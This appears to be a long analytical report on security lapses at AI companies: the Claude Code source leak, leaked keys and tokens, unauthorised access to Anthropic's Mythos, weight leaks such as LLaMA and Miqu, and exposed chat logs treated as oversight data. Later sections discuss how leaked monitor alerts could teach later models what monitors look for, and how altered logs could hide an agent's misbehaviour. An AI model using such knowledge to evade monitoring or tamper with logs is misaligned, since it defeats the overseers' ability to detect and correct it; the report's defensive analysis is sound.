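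Copies of the code remained online after Anthropic withdrew the version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one public copy on GitHub had itself been copied 82,000 times. Anthropic sent copyright notices to have the copies removed. According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PCMag, GitHub at first reported acting against a network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then cut the request to one repository and 96 copies, and acknowledged that the first takedown had reached more projects than it intended. Criminals also exploited interest in the leak. The Hacker News cites the security company Zscaler's finding that some supposed copies of the code installed programs that steal data.

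People disagreed about how much the leak mattered. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because every installed copy of Claude Code contained the compressed version and the relevant instructions to the model. Outside developers had already worked out parts of how the program works. But the original code also had the programmers' comments, names and file structure, which make it much easier to understand. It revealed unreleased features, including one called Kairos that lets Claude keep working in the background when the user is away. Axios says that internal data on model performance leaked as well.

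For AI safety, the most sensitive material was probably the code that restricts the agent. Claude Code has roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Another commenter in InfoQ's report pointed out that attackers can get around such defences more easily if they know where they apply. Leaked monitor alerts carry a similar risk. But the code wasn't oversight data, because it contained rules for agents rather than records of what any agent had done. AI companies have also exposed users' chat logs, which are much closer to oversight data.

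Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. The company presumably meant that nobody had broken in, which is true, but thousands of people had copied code that Anthropic intended to keep private. The case could appear in a dataset of confirmed disclosures but not in one limited to intrusions.

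Nolan reports that the leak did not include Claude's weights. Some of the political reaction overlooked the difference between the leaked code and the weights. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) describes how US congressman Josh Gottheimer warned Anthropic's chief executive of risks to national security and raised the prospect of someone replicating Claude. A competitor could use the leaked code to imitate the program that surrounds the model, but would still need the weights to copy Claude itself.

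Nolan describes a similar leak of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, after which Anthropic removed the software. Axios counts the March 2026 leak as the second of its kind, while InfoQ says it was reportedly the third. By either count, Anthropic had known about this type of error for a year and had not prevented another.

### Defaults, human error and the distance to the weights

| | Microsoft's link | Anthropic's website files | Claude Code |
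|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | 20 months to nearly three years | Unknown | Probably hours, but copies remain |
| What was wrong | A link to the whole account, with full control | Drafts left on a public default | A debugging file in a public package |
| Who found it | A security company | Two researchers, separately | An intern at another company |
| Closest reported connection to secret weights | Passwords and keys in the backups | None | None |

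Unsafe defaults explain only some of these exposures. The website system clearly had one, and the software that built Claude Code reportedly did too. In Microsoft's case, according to Wiz, the user chose what the link gave access to, what it allowed people to do, and when it expired. Azure's weakness was that it set no limit on how long a link could last and kept no list of links. A safer default would probably have prevented the exposure of Anthropic's drafts, but it might not have stopped a Microsoft researcher from setting the link to expire in 2051.

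Anthropic attributed both of its cases to "human error", and Microsoft's account also begins with a researcher's mistake. That explanation is accurate but not very informative, because people at every company forget settings and skip steps. It is more useful to ask why the mistakes weren't corrected. At Microsoft, a scan detected the mistake, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Anthropic relied on staff to remember to mark each draft as private, and on someone to complete a manual step correctly at each release of Claude Code.

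Outsiders found all three mistakes and published what they found or told the company or a journalist. Public cases will mostly be like this, because a company that finds and closes an open folder itself has little reason to tell anyone, and an outsider who wanted to use the data would have kept quiet. The three cases therefore don't show that AI companies rarely find their own mistakes.

Microsoft's link was on a public page for years before Wiz reported it, while the Claude Code leak became public within hours, probably because many developers use the program and examine new versions. People may now find mistakes in less popular places faster too. Nolan notes that AI coding tools can automate the search for publicly accessible files and spot patterns in their names that a person might miss. That helps both honest researchers and thieves, and leaves a company less time to correct a setting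 before someone finds it.

Neither of Anthropic's mistakes is good evidence about how it stores weights. One involved an outside company's website software and the other a channel for distributing software to the public, and neither system needs access to model weights. Anthropic also appears to put far more effort into protecting weights than into securing those systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company told prospective investors that it had postponed training a new frontier model while it strengthened safeguards against theft. A delay of more than a month is costly, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a promise would be, though it doesn't show that the safeguards work.

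The Microsoft case is more worrying, even though its published models were no secret. Researchers at any AI company may need to share a few files from a large store with a collaborator or an outside evaluator, and Microsoft's researchers did this with a link that gave access to the entire store. If an unreleased checkpoint had been in the same account, anyone with the link could have copied it. The passwords and keys in the backups might also have given access to other systems. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. The same link would then have exposed only files that Microsoft had chosen to share, although a stranger could still have altered them.

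## What have leaked credentials given access to?

Leaked credentials from AI companies have let outsiders use unreleased models, access private model files and training data, and change models that other people download. Security researchers found most of the known leaks and reported them to the owners. The main exception was in April 2026, when people without Anthropic's approval used its restricted model Mythos, reportedly with the help of a contractor's valid access.

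### Permissions and lifetime

The harm a leaked key can do depends on what it permits and how long it works. At an AI company, a key that only allows querying a model is less dangerous than one that allows copying the weights, because the company can't recall a copy. Someone with a key that allows changing files can harm everyone who later downloads them.

The longer a leaked key works, the more time a thief has to find it. Suppose a published key has a 1 percent chance each day of reaching a thief (an invented figure). A key that expires after an hour would reach a thief in time in about 1 of 2,400 leaks, while a key that works for 59 days would do so in 45 percent of them. The real chance probably isn't the same every day. Companies such as GitGuardian constantly scan new public code, and thieves can do the same, so much of the risk may come in the first hours.

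AI development produces many keys because one project often uses several outside services, each of which issues its own keys. A team may record its training runs with Weights & Biases, store models on the sharing site Hugging Face and call other companies' models through their APIs. Wiz's *Exposure Report* lists 23 types of AI-related key that ordinary leak scanners often miss. Scanners typically detect a key by its format, so they can miss a new service's keys until someone adds that format.

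### How many AI companies leak keys

Wiz looked for leaked keys at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. It found at least one verified leak at 65 percent of them, or about 30 companies. It named only LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, so the study doesn't show how the frontier labs on the list compared with the rest.

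Wiz's search went further than most, covering old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal projects as well as the companies' current public code. Wiz found a leak at one company that had no public code of its own and only 14 members on GitHub, but none at another that had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz had expected leaks at every AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub, and it took the second company's result as a sign that companies can prevent them.

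SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) quotes the Wiz study's researchers, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy, as saying that fast development and open collaboration can easily outpace security controls. That may be right, but Wiz had no comparison group of other software companies, and a search this thorough might find leaks at two-thirds of them as well. The 65 percent figure also counts a company that leaked one minor key the same as one that exposed a thousand models.

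LangChain and ElevenLabs both leaked keys to their own products. LangChain's keys gave access to its account on LangSmith, a service developers use to record and inspect what their AI applications do. Some of the keys also allowed whoever held them to manage the organisation's account. The LangSmith leak is the closest to oversight data of those Wiz described, although Wiz did not say what records the account held. The ElevenLabs key was in a settings file, and Wiz linked that leak to the practice of letting AI tools write code.

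Both companies fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Wiz counted warnings, not companies, so the number of companies that answered is unknown. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. A missing contact address is a security problem because a key is likely to stay valid if its owner never receives the warning.

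### Keys to unreleased models

A member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one of the company's keys in code on GitHub. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training on a particular set of data), including an unreleased version of the chatbot Grok. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the others on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. The key remained valid for at least 59 days after the first warning.

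GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use its bug bounty programme, which handles flaw reports from outsiders, and a few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. Removing the code doesn't cancel the key, so anyone who had copied the key could have kept using it until xAI cancelled it. Neither xAI nor the employee answered questions from KrebsOnSecurity.

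The first alert went to the employee who had leaked the key, and they may have missed it or not understood it. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, saw signs of weak key management and too little internal monitoring. The 59 days support that view. A security team that monitored public code for its company's keys could have cancelled this one in March without the employee's help.

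GitGuardian documented that the key could query the models, but not that it could change them or copy their weights. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, nevertheless warned that an attacker might adjust the models for their own purposes or plant code in software that others use. Caturegli raised a narrower and more convincing concern, that private models probably learned from company data and might reveal some of it in their answers. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to user data or US government data.

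KrebsOnSecurity later reported that someone had published another xAI key, which let anyone interact with more than four dozen of the company's models. The two leaks suggest a wider weakness in how xAI issued and tracked keys, since each key gave access to dozens of models. A key limited to the one or two models its owner was working on would have exposed far less.

### Private model files and training data

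A token for a storage service can expose more than a key like xAI's, because it may let the holder download the model itself. Wiz found that a Hugging Face token from an unnamed company on the Forbes list gave access to about 1,000 private models. Weights & Biases keys from the company's employees exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz did not report that anyone had downloaded the models, or say how valuable they were. But read access on Hugging Face normally includes a model's files, so anyone who found the token could probably have downloaded secret weights.

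In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware, and to more than 10,000 private models and over 2,500 datasets.

Lasso's researchers also downloaded a private Microsoft model using an older type of token that Hugging Face had declared obsolete. These tokens could no longer make changes, but they could still read files. Owners who think a token no longer works have little reason to cancel it, so partly disabling a token type can be more dangerous than leaving it fully active. Hugging Face fixed the problem after Lasso reported it.

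Lanyado wrote of being able to "steal" the 10,000 models, and put the word in quotation marks. The researchers had listed what the tokens could reach, but the article shows only the Microsoft download. Many of the private models were probably experiments or small variations on public ones. Each token reached about six private models on average, while the single token that Wiz found two years later reached about 1,000.

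### Write access

Lasso's most serious finding was that some leaked tokens gave write access to models that were already public. The tokens of 655 users, or 39 percent of the total, had permission to write as well as read, and 77 of them could write to organisations' accounts. Lasso gained full control of the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, all of which had models with millions of downloads. To prove it, the researchers created a model entry called "test" in Meta's account.

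As with Microsoft's sharing link, a stranger could have replaced models that users trusted. Lasso could also write to 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Altering a dataset in this way, known as data poisoning, could have affected the models that other people trained on it. Lanyado did not report that anyone had tampered with a model or dataset. Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

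Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not finding and cancelling its users' exposed tokens, as GitHub did with some of its own. That would have shortened the tokens' lifetime without users having to notice the exposure. It would not have reduced the tokens' permissions, which were also a problem because few of the 655 users are likely to have needed write access for every task they did with the token.

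### Keys stored on a platform

The owners of the tokens Lasso found had published them by mistake, but keys can also leak from a platform that stores them. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of its site where people run demonstrations of AI applications. Spaces stores the keys that these applications often need to use other services. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* quotes the company as having "suspicions" that someone had accessed some of these keys. The company did not confirm how many users or applications were affected, and TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that it urged users to replace their keys.

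Hugging Face cancelled its own tokens, but a stored key to another company's service would keep working until the customer or that company cancelled it. According to SC Magazine's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, Hugging Face also removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations, to make activity easier to trace and audit. When several people share one token, a log of its use can't show which of them did what. The company planned to replace its broad read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which can be limited to particular models and actions.

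These changes address both permissions and record-keeping, but they don't show how the intruder got in, which may have been through a wrong setting, a software flaw or another stolen credential. Hugging Face cancelled credentials again after an intrusion in July 2026 that involved an AI agent, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration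 supported the account.

A group of unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A breach at Mercor, a training start-up that works with several AI developers, had revealed details of that format. Bloomberg's unnamed source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use its models and related software. The source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

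The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos. The evidence about what the group did with it is weaker, because it comes from someone who apparently took part and had reason to play it down. This person said the group only wanted to try new models, had run no prompts about cybersecurity, and had chosen harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's attention.

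Anthropic told CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access from a vendor's environment, and that it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It did not confirm the contractor's role or the guess about the model's location. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* says the activity seemed to involve an outside development platform, not the systems Anthropic uses to serve customers. Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights.

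If Bloomberg's account is right, ordinary access errors played a large part. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) says that the group relied on ordinary, well-known techniques. Guessing a model's location should not give anyone access to it, because the system should still check whether the account may use that model. Either the contractor's account had permission to use Mythos or the system did not check. Either way, the contractor had more access than Anthropic presumably intended, which makes this a misconfiguration. The group's reported access to other unreleased models suggests that permissions were too broad in general, not just in one forgotten setting on Mythos.

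The misconfiguration may have been Anthropic's, the vendor's or both, and it was only part of the cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the contractor's worker gave colleagues access to the model, which is insider misuse. Tighter permissions would have kept this worker from using Mythos, but they could not have stopped a worker who needed the model for their job from sharing it.

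*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, and Lindner estimated that this included thousands of people. His argument is sound for any model with that many users, but the leak reportedly happened through a contractor who evaluated models, and such a person might have had access even if Anthropic had given none to other companies.

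Lindner also said that if a random online group could get in, China already had, but this was a guess. The group had a member with valid access. A foreign intelligence service would have needed to find or recruit someone similar, which is plausible but not certain. In June, Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were among the reasons the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Those concerns don't show that anyone else had used the April group's route.

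### Researchers' tests and hostile use

The cases differ in what the credentials opened and in who is known to have used them.

| Case | What the credentials reached | Who is known to have used them |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Private model files, datasets, and write access to well-known public models | Researchers |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Unknown | Probably an intruder |
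| First xAI key, 2025 | Use of at least 60 models | Researchers |
| Second xAI key, 2025 | Use of more than four dozen models | Nobody reported |
| LangChain keys, 2025 | The company's account on a service for recording AI applications | Researchers |
| Unnamed company in Wiz's study, 2025 | About 1,000 private models, and training data | Researchers |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of Mythos and reportedly other unreleased models | Unauthorised users |

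Only the Spaces and Mythos cases involved people who did not intend to report what they found, and the Mythos group said it meant no harm. There is no known hostile use of the published keys, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because a researcher who tests a key usually can't see who used it earlier.

The Spaces and Mythos cases also began differently from the rest. The Spaces keys were in a platform's private storage, and the Mythos group reportedly used a contractor's work access. Searching public code for leaked keys, which GitGuardian and Wiz recommend and sell, probably would not have prevented either case.

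## Have model weights ever leaked, and how?

Restricted model weights have leaked at least three times: from the image service NovelAI in 2022, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. In October 2026 criminals also reached some customers' unfinished models at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses. Nobody has reported that an open storage bucket caused any of these cases. In the Meta and Mistral cases, the file probably came from someone with permission to have it.

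### The International AI Safety Report's finding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

The finding covers only confirmed thefts. Bengio and colleagues treat leakage as a separate way for closed weights to get out, so a customer who publishes a file they were allowed to hold doesn't contradict it. Usually only the owner can confirm that a file is genuine.

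### Fireworks AI, 2026

Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider that had been breached the day before. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 9 November Fireworks acknowledged an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), "incomplete models" meant incomplete model weights.

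It is unclear which intrusion reached the weights. Claims Journal attributes the loss to misused credentials. But Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists only secrets, account information and billing information for that attack, and mentions datasets and other AI data in connection with the development machines. If Greig is right, the cause of the loss is unknown, because nobody has said publicly how the attackers got into the cloud provider.

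"Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished, or that the intruders reached only part of a file. An unfinished checkpoint can usually run, though less well than the final model, but part of a file may be useless. Some of the models may have been open-weight models adapted for customers, which Fireworks runs for companies such as the software maker Notion. A thief who took one of these would gain only the customer's adaptation, since anyone can download the original.

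The criminals may have been looking for keys rather than weights. Fireworks linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A group doing this mainly needs working keys, which fits the report in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) that the 6 October intruder reached keys a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs.

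The December 2025 finding now needs a qualification, because Fireworks has confirmed that criminals had access to customers' model weights it held. But there is no public evidence that the criminals took a complete, working model, let alone a frontier one.

Two other AI companies suffered intrusions in 2026 with no reported loss of secret weights. Hackers stole source code from Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. In July an intruder accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

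### NovelAI, 2022

NovelAI, which sells access to models that write stories and draw pictures, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Subscribers could request pictures through the website, but the company did not release the weights. Three days after the launch, someone broke into its code repositories, and an archive of source code and checkpoints soon spread through a file-sharing network.

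NovelAI confirmed the breach and the loss of software and source code, but did not explain in its announcement how the intruder got in. Much of the evidence that the checkpoints were genuine came from users, who ran the leaked model with the paid service's settings and checked whether it produced the same image.

Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, may also have confirmed the checkpoint leak in its copyright complaints. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a November 2022 complaint in which the company objects to the distribution of its leaked checkpoint files. Other participants dismissed the post as spam, so it is weak evidence on its own. But GitHub (2022) also published a takedown notice filed under NovelAI's name at the end of that month.

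Hobbyists combined the leaked model with others and trained it further. Many users believed that a popular model called Anything V3 contained NovelAI's weights. Takedown notices could remove such files from large websites, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

This case is hard to reconcile with the finding of no confirmed theft, since an outsider broke in and the weights leaked. Bengio and colleagues may have left it out because NovelAI's announcement mentioned software and not weights, or because they focus on the most capable general-purpose models. Most people would still call it a theft, even though NovelAI had built its image model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

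### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies, who had to apply and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to a copy that anyone could download.

Meta did not publicly name a culprit. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended the release as a balance between openness and responsibility. It also asked websites to remove copies, which suggests the files were real. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question how the company had weighed the risks before releasing the model.

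By then the restriction no longer had much effect. Within days of the leak, programmers had versions of LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak may have led to this change by making restricted release look pointless, but demand could explain it just as well, since Meta said more than 100,000 people had requested the original.

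Meta had intentionally put complete copies of the model on computers at many institutions, so a single recipient could make it public. The leak did not require a wrong setting, a stolen password or a software flaw.

### Mistral's "Miqu", 2024

In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, and had given it to a few customers so they could start work quickly. The leaked copy stored each weight with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller but the model's output somewhat worse.

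Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. Other users then published modified versions.

Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had newer models by then. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a leaked model soon loses its commercial value. A similar leak of a company's newest model would do far more harm, particularly if the company had withheld that model because of its capabilities.

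### Which causes fit

| Case | How the weights got out | Closest cause | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | An intruder entered the company's code repositories | Unknown | How the intruder got in |
| LLaMA | Someone shared a copy from the research release | Insider | Who shared it, and whether Meta had approved that person |
| Miqu | A customer's employee posted a copy | Insider | Why the employee did it |
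| Fireworks | Criminals used internal credentials, and later a breached cloud provider | Leaked credential, at least on 6 October | How the credentials leaked, how the provider's breach began, and which intrusion reached the weights |

Misconfiguration may have contributed to the Fireworks case, but it is not known to be the main cause of any of the four cases. 林 reports that after the attacks, Fireworks removed unnecessary privileges and restricted network routes. Some accounts evidently had more access than they needed, but companies often tighten permissions after an attack even if loose permissions didn't contribute to it. NovelAI could have made a similar mistake. For example, if the same login gave access to both its source code and its checkpoints, separating them might have kept the weights from leaking.

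Better cloud settings would not have prevented the LLaMA or Miqu leak. The people with access worked for other organisations, so "insider" describes them only loosely. An employer can limit what a member of staff may copy, but Meta could not control a file on a university's computer. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers query the model through an interface, but that would have prevented much of the research it wanted to encourage.

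### Thefts that may be missing from the record

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and working, so an owner without good access logs may never notice. The three older leaks became widely known because someone put the files online, but a spy or competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model private. Mensch said the Miqu copy carried a watermark. This hidden mark can help an owner recognise its file when a copy appears on a public website, but the owner can't check a copy that stays private.

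The Fireworks case shows that even an alert victim can be slow to learn what it has lost. In its first notice in October, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林. It issued the notice that mentioned incomplete models about a month later, after an outside firm had investigated and intruders had returned through the cloud provider. If the 6 October attack reached the weights, the first notice was wrong. 杨 reports that the investigation was still under way and might find further effects.

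Fireworks also had customers to warn. Notion published its own notice after Fireworks told it that attackers might have accessed its customers' data. An AI company that loses only its own weights has no customers to warn, and for most of this period few rules required it to tell anyone else. It might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or revealing a weakness.

A government could know about a theft that the victim hasn't discovered. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence. An agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might be unwilling to reveal what it knew.

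None of this is evidence that secret thefts have happened, and the absence of known cases can at best limit how common they might be. Some uses of a stolen model would be hard to hide. Users recognised Mistral's style in Miqu within days, so a company that sold access to a stolen frontier model would run a serious risk of detection, while an intelligence service that used the model only on its own computers would run much less risk.

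### Distillation is not weight theft

Officials and journalists often describe distillation as theft too. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The original weights stay on their owner's servers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups also distil models legitimately.

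The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling US models in a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also said the companies broke the US developers' terms of use and sent requests through intermediaries to get around regional restrictions.

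The agencies date DeepSeek's work to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The dates or the list must be wrong, so there is reason for caution about the finer details. The error doesn't undermine the broader accusation, since Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had separately accused several of the same companies.

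Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Kimi-K3 has its own weights, and Moonshot had to supply the computing power and engineering to train it. Someone who steals weights doesn't have to repeat that work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes weights as the combined result of computing power, collected and processed data, and improvements to algorithms. The thief also gets the original model, while a distilled model may match it on some tasks and fall short on others.

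Distillation can still save a great deal of money. According to Axios, White House official Michael Kratsios said it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that it can strip away safeguards.

To defend against distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another. These measures would not protect a checkpoint in a badly configured storage account, and a rival could still collect the model's answers after the account was fixed.

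## What happens when the logs used to oversee AI are exposed, altered or missing?

Exposed logs can reveal private conversations and working passwords to strangers. Altered logs can mislead the people who rely on them, and missing logs can hide an intrusion or an AI system's misbehaviour. Most of the known cases are exposures, because outsiders can find an open database but usually can't tell that someone has changed a record or that a company never made one. These exposures mainly involve customers' chats, not the internal stores where AI labs keep monitor alerts and test results.

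### Exposed logs

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had a log database open to the internet with no password. Wiz, the security company that found Microsoft's sharing link, checked the company's public-facing systems after DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model drew wide attention, and it found the database within minutes. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. DeepSeek promptly closed the database when Wiz reported it.

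The earliest entries dated from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz announced the discovery on a Wednesday, which was 29 January, so the entries covered about three weeks at most. The database may have been open for less time than that, if DeepSeek opened it only days before Wiz looked, or for much longer, if DeepSeek routinely deleted old entries. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had got in, but it needed only minutes to find the database, so others could easily have found it too.

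The keys made this more than a privacy problem, since anyone who read the log could try them on other systems.

302.ai, which gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, left a much larger store open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million files in a public storage bucket on Microsoft's cloud. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs and over 26,000 compressed archives of conversations and attached files. Some chats contained birth dates, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. Others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, so some of the people affected may never have heard of 302.ai. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) adds that the leak also included business documents.

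302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but couldn't be certain, and it found no evidence that criminals had copied anything.

Pictures, video and sound took up about 22.3 of the 22.7 terabytes, so the chat logs, archives and documents must have fitted into the remaining 0.4 terabytes or so. Logs are harder to protect than weights in one respect, because text takes up so little space. If a log entry takes up a kilobyte (an assumed size), a million entries would download in about eight seconds over a one-gigabit connection, compared with four and a half hours for a two-terabyte model. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system or how fast, could therefore stop the theft of a model without slowing the theft of logs.

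Veritone, an AI contractor for the US government, exposed internal system logs in March 2024. According to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets*, the security company UpGuard found two open databases with about 550 gigabytes of data, which also included employees' credentials, AI training data and records from government clients. UpGuard thought a misconfiguration was the likely cause. The database software did not require a login by default, and the databases stayed open even though they ran on Microsoft's government cloud, which has its own access requirements. Veritone closed them by 30 March, about a week after UpGuard found them, but it is unclear how long they had been open.

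Chat apps built on other companies' models have had similar exposures. A researcher called Harry told 404 Media about having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of one such app, Chat & Ask AI, because its developers had misconfigured its storage. The files held complete chats, the time of each chat and the settings users had chosen for the model.

*Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, describes an open database at the app maker Vyro AI that held only several days of logs. Search engines had listed the database as early as February 2025, so it may have been open for months. Deleting logs after a few days limits how much an intruder can copy at once, but anyone who returned every few days could have collected months of conversations.

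Researchers found all five of these stores. Attackers have also reached chat logs, though no one has reported that they did so through an open database. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that the second incident at Fireworks exposed some Notion AI chats along with other customer data.

### How closely customer chats resemble oversight data

Customer chats resemble the transcripts that a lab's safety team reviews. The 302.ai records contained the user's prompts, the model's answers, the name of the model and the time, all of which a reviewer would need. The same stored chat can be both a customer record and oversight data, since AI companies screen customers' conversations for misuse. But transcripts are only one kind of oversight data, and the exposed stores had little that resembled the other kinds.

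| Oversight data | Closest material reported in the exposed stores |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Chats at DeepSeek, 302.ai, Chat & Ask AI and Vyro AI |
| Tool-call logs | DeepSeek's records of its internal services, which show what software did but not necessarily what a model chose to do |
| Reasoning traces | None, though some of DeepSeek's chats may have included R1's reasoning |
| Monitor alerts | None |
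| Evaluation results | None |

A leaked chat mainly harms the person who wrote it, while leaked monitor alerts could help anyone who wants to avoid the monitor. A lab can cancel a leaked key in minutes, but it would have to change the monitor to make leaked alerts useless. If the alerts stayed online, they could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn what the monitor looks for.

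None of these reports concerns a frontier lab's store of monitor alerts or evaluation results, so they don't show how often labs leave such stores open. The DeepSeek case comes closest because DeepSeek trains leading models, but the records Wiz described seem to come from its public services. A lab might keep its monitoring records in the same kind of database, where a missing password would be just as easy to overlook. But the DeepSeek case would be little evidence of the risk to a lab that keeps these records on an internal network nobody can reach from the internet.

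### Altered logs

Write access to a log is worse than read access. If a stranger can only read the log, they learn what is in it, but the company still has an accurate record. Write access also lets them delete entries, change them or add false ones, and the company then has to doubt every entry because it can't tell which are genuine. For example, staff investigating an agent's odd behaviour might find 37 entries for the relevant hour and no sign that three others had been deleted.

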